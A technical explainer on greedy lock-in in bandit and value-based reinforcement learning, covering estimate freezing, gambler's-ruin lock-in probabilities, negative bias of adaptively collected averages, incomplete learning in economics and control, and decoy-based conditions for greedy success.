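# Greedy lock-in: how bandit and value-based reinforcement learners abandon an underestimated action

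## Bandits, action values and the greedy rule

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards that its own actions bring. Greedy lock-in is a failure in which the learner permanently abandons the best available action because its estimate of that action's value is too low. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate gets feedback only on that action, so an estimate that is wrongly low may never be corrected. The literature has other names for this. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) uses "learning failure" for runs in which only a few of the choices fall on the best action. It uses "incomplete learning" for a weaker condition, a positive probability that the learner chooses the best action only finitely often.

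### The bandit

The simplest setting for lock-in is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions, or "arms", each with an unknown average reward. MIT's *Reinforcement learning* (2022), a chapter of course notes, traces the name to "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, which has one arm and takes your money. In each round, the learner receives a reward drawn at random from the chosen action's distribution, which stays the same from round to round.

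In one example from Slivkins's textbook, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a news site picks a headline for each visitor and sees whether the visitor clicks. The site never finds out whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different headline. In another, an investor puts a dollar into one stock each morning and sees from the evening prices how every stock did. In the usual terms, which *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also uses, the investor has full feedback and the news site has bandit feedback, which covers only the action it played.

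### Estimating an action value

The action value of an action a, written Q(a), is the expected reward from taking it. An action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0 has an action value of 0.7, although no single round gives a reward of 0.7. A learner that knew all the action values would have nothing left to learn, but in practice it has only estimates. By convention, Q(a) also stands for the estimate, and the actual expected reward is called the action's true value.

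The natural estimate is the average of the rewards that the action has paid so far. The learner does not have to store them all. Suppose that it has taken the action n − 1 times, with average Q, and that the nth try pays r. The old rewards add up to (n − 1)Q, so the new average is ((n − 1)Q + r)/n, which rearranges to

Q ← Q + (r − Q)/n.

The difference r − Q is the gap between the reward received and the reward the learner expected, and each update moves the estimate by one nth of that gap. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the estimate goes to 1, then 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. On the first try n is 1, so the first reward replaces the estimate's starting value. As n grows the steps shrink, and by the law of large numbers the estimate settles on the true value, as long as the learner keeps taking the action. Lock-in occurs when the learner stops taking the best action.

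Many learners use a constant step size α, a number between 0 and 1, in place of 1/n:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

Recent rewards then count for more than old ones, which suits problems where the rewards drift over time, but the estimate never fully converges. With α = 0.1, an estimate exactly at a true value of 0.7 moves to 0.73 after a reward of 1 and to 0.63 after a reward of 0. After n tries, the starting value still has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ in the estimate, which at α = 0.1 is about 35% after ten tries.

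### The greedy rule and regret

The greedy rule is to always take the action with the highest estimated value, which is called exploitation. Exploration means taking a different action to learn its value.

There are good reasons to use the greedy rule. Foster and Rakhlin's monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) introduces it as a natural first attempt, because its counterpart in statistics, choosing the function that best fits the data, works well when someone else has collected the data. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) adds practical reasons. Exploration can be wasteful or risky for the current user, while later users get most of the benefit, and it complicates the engineering. An online platform also cannot force its customers to try products that nobody has reviewed. If customers each read all the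 reviews and buy whatever looks best, they collectively follow the greedy rule, whether or not anyone intended it.

Regret measures what a learner's choices cost it: the expected reward lost by not taking the best action in every round. Write μ* for the highest true value and μ(aₜ) for the true value of the action taken in round t. Regret after T rounds is then

Regret(T) = (μ* − μ(a₁)) + (μ* − μ(a₂)) + … + (μ* − μ(a_T)).

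The formula compares averages, so choosing the best action adds nothing to regret, even in a round where it happens to pay 0. Regret is also cumulative. In Foster and Rakhlin's example of a doctor choosing among treatments, it reflects how well every patient fared, not just whether the doctor eventually found the right treatment. If a learner takes inferior actions ever more rarely, its regret grows more slowly than T and its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A learner locked in to an inferior action loses the same expected amount in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Slivkins and colleagues use this difference in growth to separate success from failure.

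### What the learner does not see

Foster and Rakhlin use the term "counterfactual reward" for the reward an untaken action would have produced in a given round. A bandit learner never observes counterfactual rewards, so it uses the estimate Q(a) to predict the reward it would get from taking action a. The greedy rule chooses the action with the highest estimate. The next reward tests only that action's estimate, and the other estimates go untested because they are lower.

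A lemma in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes the point exact for two arms. Under the greedy rule, the lower of the two averages can never rise. The learner takes the arm with the higher average, so only that average can change. If it drops below the other, the lower of the two averages has fallen, and otherwise the lower average is unchanged.

Foster and Rakhlin trace the greedy rule's failure to partial feedback. If each round revealed the reward of every action, the greedy learner would still be learning while acting, but it would be doing ordinary statistical estimation, with the usual guarantees.

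### Situations with states

Most problems in reinforcement learning also have states, such as positions on a board. The estimate then becomes Q(s,a), one number for each pair of state and action, and the greedy rule picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) in the current state s. In a contextual bandit, as MIT's notes define it, each state has its own bandit problem. In the general case, the action also influences which state comes next, so its value must include later rewards, and the update uses the immediate reward plus an estimate of those later rewards. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation*, treat the bandit as the single-state case. They explain that the general case is harder because rewards may come late, so early estimates need not be a random sample of what an action is worth, and because the estimates depend on one another. As in a bandit,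 though, when a learner with a table of estimates takes action a in state s, it updates Q(s,a) and leaves its estimates for the other actions in s unchanged.

### A safe action and a risky one

Two actions are enough to show lock-in. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the learner knows this. The risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, but the learner does not know this probability. If the two actions' estimated values are tied, the learner takes the risky one. The risky action's true value is 0.2 higher, so a learner that takes the safe action for 1,000 rounds accumulates a regret of 200.

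Because the learner already knows the safe value, its choice depends only on Q(risky). The greedy rule takes the risky action as long as Q(risky) is at least 0.5. Suppose the learner keeps a running average and its first three risky tries give rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The estimate goes to 1, then to 0.5, which is still high enough for another risky try, and then to 0.33. In round four the learner takes the safe action and receives 0.5, as it expected. This reward gives it no new information about the risky action, so the estimates stay at 0.33 and 0.5 and it chooses the safe action in every later round.

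Economists who study "strategic experimentation" use a similar set-up, with a known safe arm and an uncertain risky one, as Banihashem and colleagues recount. In Foster and Rakhlin's example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4. Their greedy learner tries each action once, and if the uncertain action fails on that try, which happens with probability 1/4, the learner is stuck with the sure one. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) gives a more general argument for one arm with a fixed reward and one with an unknown reward distribution. Taking the fixed arm doesn't change the learner's beliefs, so any deterministic rule that depends only on those beliefs, and not on time, will keep choosing the fixed arm forever once it has chosen it.

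### Lock-in and its two sources

Lock-in occurs when a learner permanently abandons the best action because its estimate of that action is too low. Permanent abandonment is not a fault in itself, since a good learner should abandon the worse actions. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) proves that a greedy learner almost surely commits to a single arm. If it took two arms with different true values infinitely often, both averages would converge to those values, the better arm's average would eventually stay higher, and the learner would stop returning to the worse arm. The proof does not establish which arm the learner commits to, so it leaves open whether the learner settles on the best arm or locks in to a worse one.

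Overestimating an action does less damage than underestimating it, because a greedy learner keeps taking the overestimated action and can correct its estimate. MIT's notes include this comparison as a study question. Suppose a learner tries each new action three times before turning greedy, and can always take a safe action that pays 0.5. One new action pays 1 with probability 0.9 but happens to pay 0 in all three trials. Another pays 1 with probability 0.1 but happens to pay 1 in all three. Each of these runs has a probability of one in a thousand. The learner keeps taking the overestimated action, which mostly pays 0, and four straight failures lower its average to 3/7, below the safe value. The learner never takes the underestimated action again, so its estimate stays at 0.

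An estimate can be too low without any bad luck, because the learner started it there. Programs often start every estimate at zero, as the code in MIT's notes does. In the safe-and-risky example, a starting value of 0 puts the risky action behind before the first round, so a greedy learner is certain never to try it.

The other source is unlucky early rewards. The estimate starts high enough for the learner to try the action, but chance then lowers it below the alternative's, as in the run of 1, 0 and 0. This happens only in some runs, so this kind of lock-in has a probability. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) describes the classic case. Two actions pay 0 or 1, and the learner starts with one sample of each, in which the better action returns 0 and the worse returns 1. The worse action's average may fall after that, but it can never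 reach 0 because its record contains a 1. The learner therefore never tries the better action again, since its average stays at 0.

Fixing one source of underestimation does not necessarily fix the other. High starting values get every action tried, but Poole and Mackworth warn that when rewards are noisy, a good action can still get a low estimate by chance and never recover. With a constant step size, the starting value also affects whether bad luck causes lock-in. If the risky action starts at 0.5 with α = 0.1, a single reward of 0 on the first try lowers its estimate to 0.45, and the greedy learner never chooses it again. If it starts at 0.6, the same reward lowers the estimate to 0.54, so the learner tries it again.

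### Four remedies and a related problem

In epsilon-greedy exploration, the learner follows the greedy rule, except that with a small probability epsilon it picks an action at random. Optimistic initial values start every estimate above any plausible reward, so the learner tries each action until experience lowers its estimate. An upper confidence bound (UCB) is an action's estimate plus a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries the action and grows slowly while it does not. The learner takes the action with the highest bound. In Thompson sampling, the learner draws a value for each action from its beliefs about that action and takes the action with the highest draw.

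*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses a broadly similar failure, the five-and-ten problem. An agent that reasons about its own behaviour chooses between 5 and 10 dollars, and can take the 5 because of a false belief about what taking the 10 would bring.

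## How an underestimated action is dropped for good

### How an estimate freezes

Lock-in begins when poor rewards push the best action's estimated value below that of another action. The greedy rule then switches to the other action, and the best action's estimate stays where the last poor reward left it. Even a million more rounds would only make the other action's estimate more precise, because the learner gets no new observations of the best action.

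The learner returns to the best action only if its estimate of the rival action falls far enough, which cannot happen when the rival is the safe action.

Overestimates do not last in the same way, because the learner keeps trying the overestimated actions. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends this asymmetry to learners that sample a poor-looking alternative less often rather than avoiding it altogether.

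### The probability in the safe-and-risky example

Suppose the risky action's estimate starts at 0.5 or higher, so the learner tries it in the first round and keeps a running average from then on. That average is at least 0.5 exactly when the action has had at least as many successes as failures, so the learner drops it when its failures first outnumber its successes.

D is the number of successes minus the number of failures. It starts at 0, rises by 1 with probability 0.7 and falls by 1 with probability 0.3, and lock-in occurs when it reaches −1. This is the gambler's ruin problem. The probability of lock-in equals the probability that a gambler who starts with one dollar, bets one dollar at a time and wins each bet with probability 0.7 ever goes broke.

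Call that chance h. With probability 0.3 the first try fails and lock-in is immediate. With probability 0.7 it succeeds, and D must then fall by one point twice, each time with probability h. So

h = 0.3 + 0.7h²,

which has the solutions 1 and 3/7. The smaller one is correct. To see why, let hₙ be the probability of lock-in within n tries. It starts at h₁ = 0.3, which is below 3/7. If hₙ is at most 3/7, then hₙ₊₁ is at most 0.3 + 0.7 × (3/7)², which is 3/7 again. The probability therefore never passes 3/7, however long the run.

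A greedy learner locks in to the safe action in about 43% of runs. A failure on the first try precedes 70% of these lock-ins, and a success followed by two failures precedes another 15%. The expected regret over 1,000 rounds is about 86. This averages the locked-in runs, where regret is close to 200, with the rest, where it is zero.

The probability of dropping the risky action for good depends on the set-up. If ties went to the safe action and the learner got one free try of the risky one, the probability would be 60%, because one success followed by one failure would be enough to make the learner drop it. If the risky action's estimate started below 0.5 and the learner had no free try, the probability would be 100%.

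For a risky action that gives a reward of 1 with probability p above 0.5, the same argument gives a lock-in probability of (1 − p)/p. This is 11% at p = 0.9 and 82% at p = 0.55. Lock-in is more likely when the two actions are close in value, but it then loses less reward per round. The expected long-run loss per round is (1 − p)/p × (p − 0.5), which is largest at p ≈ 0.707, so the example's p = 0.7 is almost the worst case.

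The opposite mistake causes little regret. Suppose the risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3, so the safe action is better. D now drifts downwards, and the learner is certain to drop the risky action, after 2.5 tries on average. Its total expected regret is 0.5. A learner that wrongly drops a good risky action incurs that much regret every 2.5 rounds.

When the rival's reward is also uncertain, the learner has some chance of returning to the best action. Suppose it starts with three samples of each action: 1, 0 and 0 from the best one, and 1, 1 and 0 from a rival that gives 1 with probability 0.5. It chooses the rival, and goes back only if the rival's average falls from 2/3 to 1/3. If each 1 from the rival counts as +2 and each 0 as −1, the rival's total starts at 3 and reaches 0 when its average is 1/3. The probability x that the total ever falls by one point satisfies x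 = 0.5 + 0.5x³, which gives x ≈ 0.618. A fall of three points has probability x³, or about 24%. In the other 76% of runs, the learner never tries the best action again. Even if the learner returns, it may soon leave again, because one more 0 would lower the best action's average to 1/4, below the rival's 1/3.

Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, give an example with a much wider gap. Two actions yield a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the learner tries each once. With probability 0.01, the good action fails and the bad one succeeds, and the learner stays with the bad one for good, losing an average of 0.8 in reward per round. With probability 0.81, the reverse happens and the learner has no further regret. Lock-in is rare here, but regret still grows in proportion to time because the learner keeps losing reward in those rare runs.

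### More data before the learner turns greedy

An obvious precaution is to make the learner try the risky action several times before it starts to follow the greedy rule. If D is zero or more after those compulsory tries, the learner can still drop the action later, with probability (3/7) raised to the power D + 1. If D is negative, it drops the action at once. Adding up the cases, and doing the same for a risky action that pays 1 with probability 0.55, gives these probabilities:

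| Compulsory tries | Lock-in, p = 0.7 | Every try fails, p = 0.7 | Lock-in, p = 0.55 | Every try fails, p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 30% | 82% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.0006% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.002% | below 10⁻⁵⁰ | 28% | about 10⁻³⁵ |

A hundred tries almost eliminate lock-in when the gap between the actions is 0.2. When the gap is 0.05, they leave it at 28%.

The older argument for greedy failure relied on the runs covered by the "every try fails" columns. If all N₀ initial samples of the best action are 0, and at least one initial sample of the worse action is 1, the learner never takes the best action. This proves that failure is possible, but such runs have probability at most (1 − μ₁)^N₀, where μ₁ is the best action's true value. As Banihashem and colleagues point out, the argument therefore gives a very weak lower bound on the probability of failure once N₀ is more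 than a few. Almost all lock-ins happen because the best action's initial samples average somewhat below μ₁.

Their own theorem covers ordinary bad luck. The learner is again a stream of customers who read every earlier review and choose whichever of two products has the higher average. Each product pays 1 or 0, and the customers start with N₀ samples of each. Write Δ for the gap between the two true values. As long as these values are not too close to 0 or 1, and N₀ is above a small minimum,

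P(no customer ever chooses the better product) ≥ (C/√N₀) × exp(−C′N₀Δ²),

where C and C′ are positive constants. When Δ is no larger than about 1/√N₀, the exponential factor stays above a constant, so the failure probability is at least of order 1/√N₀. Four times as much initial data then only halves the guaranteed failure rate. The condition on Δ is mild, because if the gap is much larger, the initial samples are usually enough to identify the better product.

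The proof combines two unlucky events. It uses two thresholds just below the worse product's true value, one at a distance proportional to 1/√N₀ and the other twice as far away.

- **The better product starts low.** Its initial average lands below the lower threshold. Averages of N₀ samples typically miss the true value by around 1/√N₀, so for a small gap this has at least some constant probability.
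- **The worse product stays high.** Its average never falls below the upper threshold, however many samples it collects. Banihashem and colleagues use a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current one, to show that this has a probability at least proportional to 1/√N₀.

If both happen, the better product's average starts below the worse one's and cannot change, and the worse product's average never falls far enough for the learner to choose the better one again. The two events depend on different products' rewards, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply.

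The actual probability can be well above this lower bound, partly because the proof requires the worse product's average to stay high from its first sample, even though customers only start choosing after N₀ samples.

Pessimism does not prevent the failure. A pessimistic learner ranks each action by its average minus a penalty for uncertainty, √(η/n), where n is the number of samples and η sets the strength of the penalty. Banihashem and colleagues prove the same lower bound for any degree of pessimism, even if it varies from customer to customer, as long as N₀ is large enough relative to the strongest penalty. The abandoned action's sample count stays at N₀, so its penalty stays the same for a fixed level of pessimism. The other action's penalty shrinks as it collects more samples, so pessimism favours the action the learner is already taking. An optimistic learner adds a bonus for uncertainty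 instead, which can reduce the failure probability.

Additional actions can make lock-in more likely. If several inferior actions are close to the best one, the learner locks in as long as any one of them keeps a high average, so the bound for more than two actions is higher.

A separate theorem in the same paper covers a greedy learner that starts with beliefs instead of samples. In each round it takes the action with the higher expected value under its current beliefs. Suppose that action 1 starts out ahead of action 2 by 0.1. Then, with probability at least 0.1, the learner never tries action 2 at all. The argument is short:

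1. Updating on evidence changes the expected difference between the actions in individual runs, but leaves its average over all runs at 0.1.
2. In any run where the learner eventually tries action 2, the difference has fallen to zero or below by that point.
3. The remaining runs must therefore account for the whole 0.1. The difference cannot exceed 1 in any run, so they must make up at least a tenth of the total.

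The probability of 0.1 is an average over the situations the learner considers possible, assuming its initial beliefs are accurate. In some of these situations action 2 is worse, and ignoring it adds no regret. But if those beliefs give a high enough probability that action 2 is better, expected regret again grows in proportion to time.

### Averages that come out too low

The same asymmetry biases the data a learner collects. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that every action's average reward at a fixed round is, in expectation, no higher than its true value if two conditions hold. First, better past rewards from an action never make the learner less likely to take it, other things being equal. Second, when the learner passes over an action, that action's past rewards do not affect which other action it takes. The greedy rule, epsilon-greedy,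 Thompson sampling and a leading version of UCB all meet both conditions. The average is strictly too low in expectation whenever the number of times the action is tried depends on the rewards.

When an action's first rewards are unusually low, the learner tries it less often, so its average has less chance to recover. Unusually high first rewards lead to more tries, which bring the average back towards the true value.

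Nie and colleagues work out the bias exactly for a three-round case. The learner tries two actions once each, then takes the one with the higher reward, and a tie goes to action 1. Both actions pay 1 or 0, with true values μ₁ and μ₂. The bias in action 1's average is

−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂.

For true values of 0.7 and 0.5, the formula gives a bias of −0.0525, so action 1's expected average is 0.6475. Here action 2 pays 1 half the time, instead of always paying 0.5. The bias comes from the runs in which the learner does not try action 1 again. This happens when action 1 pays 0 and action 2 pays 1, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. In those runs, a second try would have raised action 1's average from 0 to an expected 0.35, so missing it lowers the expected average across all runs by 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.0525.

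The bias is much larger in the long run of the safe-and-risky example. In four runs out of seven, the learner keeps taking the risky action and its estimate settles on 0.7. In the other three, the estimate freezes at 0, 1/3, 2/5 or another value below 0.5. The average final estimate over all runs is about 0.45. Someone who gave equal weight to the final estimates of many such learners would conclude that the risky action is worse than the safe one.

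In simulations by Nie and colleagues, the greedy rule's bias also persists. They ran each learner 1,000 times for 500 rounds on three actions with normally distributed rewards averaging 2, 1.5 and 1. The bias in the estimated average of the best action soon went to zero under UCB but levelled off below zero under the greedy rule. They attribute the lasting bias to runs in which the greedy learner gets stuck on an inferior action, which can happen only if it underestimates the best one.

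Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that this result needs a qualification. It applies to an action picked in advance and examined at a round fixed in advance. They derive a general formula,

bias = −Cov(average, number of tries) / (expected number of tries),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two quantities tend to be high together. Under the greedy rule, a high average earns an action more tries, so the covariance is positive and the bias negative.

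A stopping rule can reverse the sign of the bias. Suppose an experimenter alternates between two actions and stops at the first success of action 1. Runs that end early have a high average for action 1 and few tries of it, so the covariance between the average and the number of tries is negative. If the true value of action 1 is 0.7, its expected average at the end is about 0.83.

Choosing which action to report has a similar effect. After three rounds of the safe-and-risky example, the risky action's expected average is 0.56 across all runs, but about 0.85 among the runs in which the learner still prefers it, because those exclude the unlucky runs. An analyst who studies only the action a bandit learner ended up favouring may therefore overestimate its value, even though the learner's averages are too low overall.

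### Incomplete learning in economics and control

According to *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017), the statistician Herbert Robbins identified the greedy rule's weakness in 1952, long before these theorems, and proposed departing from the rule at scheduled times to experiment.

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller that does not know how demand depends on price. Each price is like an arm of a bandit, since the seller sees only the sales at the price it charged. The seller plans ahead rather than acting greedily, and it experiments whenever the information is worth the cost, but it values later profits less than current ones. As Keskin and Zeevi recount, Rothschild found that even the optimal policy has a positive probability of failing to identify the best option, which came to be known as incomplete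 learning.

The safe-and-risky example shows why planning ahead doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the learner knows that the risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability either 0.7 or 0.3, and initially considers the two equally likely. Its belief depends only on D, so its best policy is to give up once D falls to some fixed level. A greedy learner gives up at −1. If a reward in the next round is worth 90% of the same reward now, the best policy gives up at −2, and the learner wrongly drops a good risky action with probability (3/7)², or 18%. At 99%, it gives up at −4 and the probability falls to 3.4%. More patience lowers the risk but never eliminates it, because at some point another try would lose more expected reward than the information would gain. A learner that plans ahead rationally accepts this remaining risk, whereas a greedy learner ignores the value of information.

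Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, later generalised the finding to a broad class of bandits in which discounting the future leads to incomplete learning. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, cite an "Incomplete Learning Theorem", by which no policy for the classical bandit with unrelated arms is guaranteed to find the best arm. In their own model, where a single unknown number determines every arm's average reward, greedy learning can succeed. But they show that adding one uninformative arm, which they call a "retirement option", is enough to make it fail again. The safe action is an arm of this kind.

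The same problem arises in control theory. An engineer choosing a setting for a system with unknown parameters can estimate them, choose the setting that would be best if the estimates were exact, observe the result and repeat. This is certainty-equivalence control, and in a bandit it amounts to the greedy rule. Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, simulated it on a linear system with two unknown parameters and reported that it converged to the correct value with probability one. According to Keskin and Zeevi, Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, disproved this conjecture with a counterexample in which the settings can converge to the edge of the permitted range even though the best setting lies elsewhere. A controller that repeats one setting learns the response at that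 setting more and more precisely but learns nothing new about how the response changes between settings.

Keskin and Zeevi show that, in their model, the estimates can converge to a wrong value inside the range, not only at its edge. At that value, the controller chooses a setting that gives no information about the unknown parameter. The observations then agree with the wrong estimate, so the controller stays at that setting.

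### The hot stove effect

In studies of people and organisations, the same mechanism is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001) introduced it in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* to explain risk aversion and resistance to change. They argued that these tendencies, which researchers usually attribute to traits such as a dislike of uncertainty, can arise simply because people and organisations repeat what has worked.

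Suppose a thousand greedy learners, none of them averse to risk, each face the choice in the safe-and-risky example separately. About 430 end up taking the safe action forever, even though its average reward is lower. If the risky action were the worse one, all thousand would end up with the safe action. Every lasting error therefore favors the safe action, which could mislead an observer into thinking the learners are risk-averse.

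Denrell (2008), in *Organizational Risk Taking*, applied the idea to companies. Researchers had seen that a company's past performance is associated with how much risk it takes, and had usually concluded that performance changes its appetite for risk. In Denrell's model, avoiding activities that have gone badly before is enough to produce the association. In other papers, Denrell used the mechanism to explain discrimination and in-group bias, since someone who has a bad first experience with a group may avoid its members and never find out that the impression was wrong.

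Experiments with people are harder to interpret because other habits also affect their choices. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* compares the hot stove effect with the tendency to rely on small samples of past experience. Small samples often contain no rare events, so people who rely on them give such events too little weight. The hot stove effect arises when people see only the payoffs of the options they chose, and it leads them to give too much weight to the worst outcomes.

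*What makes depression babies different (2024)* casts some doubt on how far mistaken beliefs explain people's caution. It reports an experiment on whether experience affects risk taking through expectations or through preferences. The hot stove effect works through expectations, because someone avoids an option when they underestimate its reward. Participants' risk taking changed, but neither their stated expectations nor their risk preferences changed discernibly. Their risk taking was significantly related to their preferences but not to their expectations. These results give no direct support for the underestimates on which the hot stove effect depends, but they do not rule it out, since people may be unable to report the estimates that guide their choices.

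## When a greedy learner recovers without exploring

In the safe-and-risky example, lock-in is permanent because the safe action's rewards carry no information about the risky action. In many other problems the actions are related. A shop that charges one price learns something about demand at nearby prices, and a neural network uses shared weights to estimate the values of different actions. If one action's rewards carry enough information about another, a greedy learner can correct a low estimate of the second action without taking it.

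### Decoys and self-identifiability

Slivkins and colleagues worked out exactly when a greedy learner recovers without exploring. In their model, the learner starts with a finite list of possible worlds, one of which is the true one. Each world gives every action an average reward. In each round, the learner finds the world with the best least-squares fit to all the rewards so far and takes the action with the highest average reward in that world. Rewards have Gaussian noise with variance 1.

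Write f\*(a) for the average reward of action a in the true world and a\* for the action that is truly best. Another world on the list, f_dec, with best action a_dec, is a decoy if

f_dec(a_dec) = f\*(a_dec) < f\*(a\*).

The best action under the decoy, a_dec, is suboptimal in the true world but has the same mean reward in both worlds. A learner that believes the decoy takes a_dec and gets the rewards the decoy predicts, so nothing it sees counts against its belief.

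A problem is self-identifiable if the exact average reward of any inferior action is enough to show that the action is inferior, even if it doesn't show which action is better. This is true exactly when the problem has no decoy. In an example from Slivkins and colleagues, the possible average rewards of three actions are (2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (7, 6, 5), and the first set is the true one. An average of 2 for action 1 rules out the third set. The other two remain possible, but in both of them another action averages 3, so action 1 is not the best.

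The main theorem has two parts. In it, K is the number of actions, T₀ is the number of initial samples, and Γ(f) is the smallest nonzero difference in a single action's average reward between world f and any other world on the list.

- **No decoy.** Whatever the initial data, the greedy learner's expected regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ(f\*))² × O(log t).
- **A decoy exists.** If the learner starts with one sample of each action, then with probability at least exp(−O(K/Γ(f_dec)²)) it takes a_dec in every later round. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to time.

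As in the earlier proof, failure follows from two unlucky events that are independent and each have positive probability. The initial samples of all the other actions land within Γ(f_dec)/2 of their values in the decoy, and the average reward of a_dec always stays within Γ(f_dec)/2 of its true value. For every action, the decoy then fits the average reward better than any alternative that gives that action a different value, so the learner keeps choosing a_dec.

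For the other half, suppose the learner has taken an inferior action many times. Its average reward is then close to the true value, so any world that gives this action the wrong value fits the data badly. The best-fitting world therefore gives it the right value. By self-identifiability, the action is inferior in that world too, so the learner does not choose it.

The theorem is much more useful for determining whether lock-in can happen than for estimating how often it does. With two actions and Γ = 0.1, K/Γ² is 200, so the theorem's lower bound on the probability of failure is tiny, though the actual probability may be far higher. A similar result covers infinite lists of worlds, but it leaves some problems where the greedy learner has not been proven either to succeed or to fail.

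### Linking the safe and risky actions

In the safe-and-risky example, a world where the risky action averages 0.4 instead of 0.7 is a decoy, because the safe action still averages 0.5 there and is therefore best. The same is true for any risky average below 0.5. A learner that could rule out all these worlds in advance would face no decoy, but it would already know that the risky action is best.

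Now suppose the learner knows that the two averages sum to 1.2 but doesn't know either one. If the risky action averaged 0.4, the safe action would have to average 0.8, but the rewards the learner gets from it average 0.5. The risky action must therefore average 0.7, so no decoy exists.

The recovery is easier to follow if the safe action is noisy too and pays 1 half the time. Each safe reward r is then an estimate of the safe average, and each risky reward r gives 1.2 − r as another estimate of that average. The least-squares fit is the average of these estimates, and the learner takes the safe action only while the fit is above 0.6. Suppose the first risky try pays 0. The fit is 1.2, so the learner switches to the safe action. If that pays 0, the fit drops to 0.6 and the learner returns to the risky action. A few safe rewards of 1 would delay its return, but the fit moves towards 0.5 whichever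 action it takes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that an average is far from its expected value, shows that the total expected regret stays below 10, however long the run.

### Which kinds of problem have decoys

Most of the links researchers usually study are too weak to prevent lock-in. Slivkins and colleagues examined several standard classes of bandit, rounding the possible values to a grid to make the lists of worlds finite.

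In a linear bandit, each action is a list of numbers, and its average reward is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by an unknown weight. With actions (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and true weights of 0.6 and 0.2, the best action is (1, 1), which averages 0.8, while (1, −1) averages 0.4. The weights 0.3 and −0.1 are a decoy, because they would make (1, −1) the best action and it would still average 0.4. A learner that keeps taking (1, −1) learns the difference between the weights but not the weights themselves. A similar construction gives a decoy for almost every linear bandit with at least two weights.

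A greedy learner can also get stuck in Lipschitz bandits, where similar actions must have similar rewards. Almost any inferior action can be the peak of a decoy world in which rewards fall away from it as fast as the similarity condition allows. Polynomial bandits, where the average reward is a polynomial function of a number such as a price, also have decoys in almost all cases. For a quadratic, one decoy is the true curve shifted slightly to one side and lowered until its peak lies on the original curve. A learner stuck at this peak may lose little per round, but it loses more in decoys whose peaks are shifted further.

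A greedy learner can succeed without exploring in some contextual bandits, where it sees features of the situation before it acts. In the linear version, one set of unknown weights converts each action's current features into its average reward. If every action's features vary in enough directions, any fixed way of choosing actions eventually provides enough information to determine all the weights, so there are no decoys and greedy succeeds. Decoys can exist if the best action depends on a weight that affects no other action, as the risky action does. Varied contexts alone don't guarantee success, since almost all Lipschitz contextual bandits have decoys.

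Slivkins and colleagues conclude that greedy succeeds only where the problem is easy. They consider any algorithm that avoids an action once the data show, with high confidence, what its average reward is and that it is inferior. This is a weak requirement, since the algorithm may keep taking any action that could still be the best. In a self-identifiable problem, every such algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than time. This weakens the case that greedy learning has special merit in these problems, but the argument compares only broad rates of growth. An algorithm that explores can still spend many more rounds on inferior actions than a greedy one.

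### Varied contexts

*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) shows that a greedy learner can succeed even when each action has its own weights, so that one action's rewards carry no information about another's. The learner keeps returning to both actions because the context changes.

Suppose a doctor gives each patient whichever of two treatments has the higher estimated benefit. Patients' scores x are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each treatment's benefit is x times an unknown weight. The first treatment's weight is 0.8, but the doctor estimates it at 0.2 and estimates the second's at 0.5. The first treatment therefore looks worse for patients with positive scores. For patients with negative scores, the same error makes its benefit look too high, and it looks better than the second treatment because 0.2x is higher than 0.5x.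 The doctor keeps giving it to these patients, who make up half the total, and their results correct the estimate.

The general condition is covariate diversity. For every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}]

must be at least some positive constant λ₀, where X is the vector of features and the indicator 1{·} keeps only the contexts on one side of a plane through the origin. In other words, however such a plane divides the contexts, those on each side still vary in every direction. With two actions, a greedy learner's estimates define such a plane, so each action continues to receive varied data whatever the estimates are. Bastani and colleagues prove that regret is then of order log T, the best possible rate, provided that near-ties between the actions are not too common.

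The condition fails if each action also has an intercept, a part of its reward that is the same in every context. If the doctor badly underestimates a treatment's intercept, that treatment can look worse for every patient. The safe-and-risky example has only intercepts, so varied contexts cannot help there.

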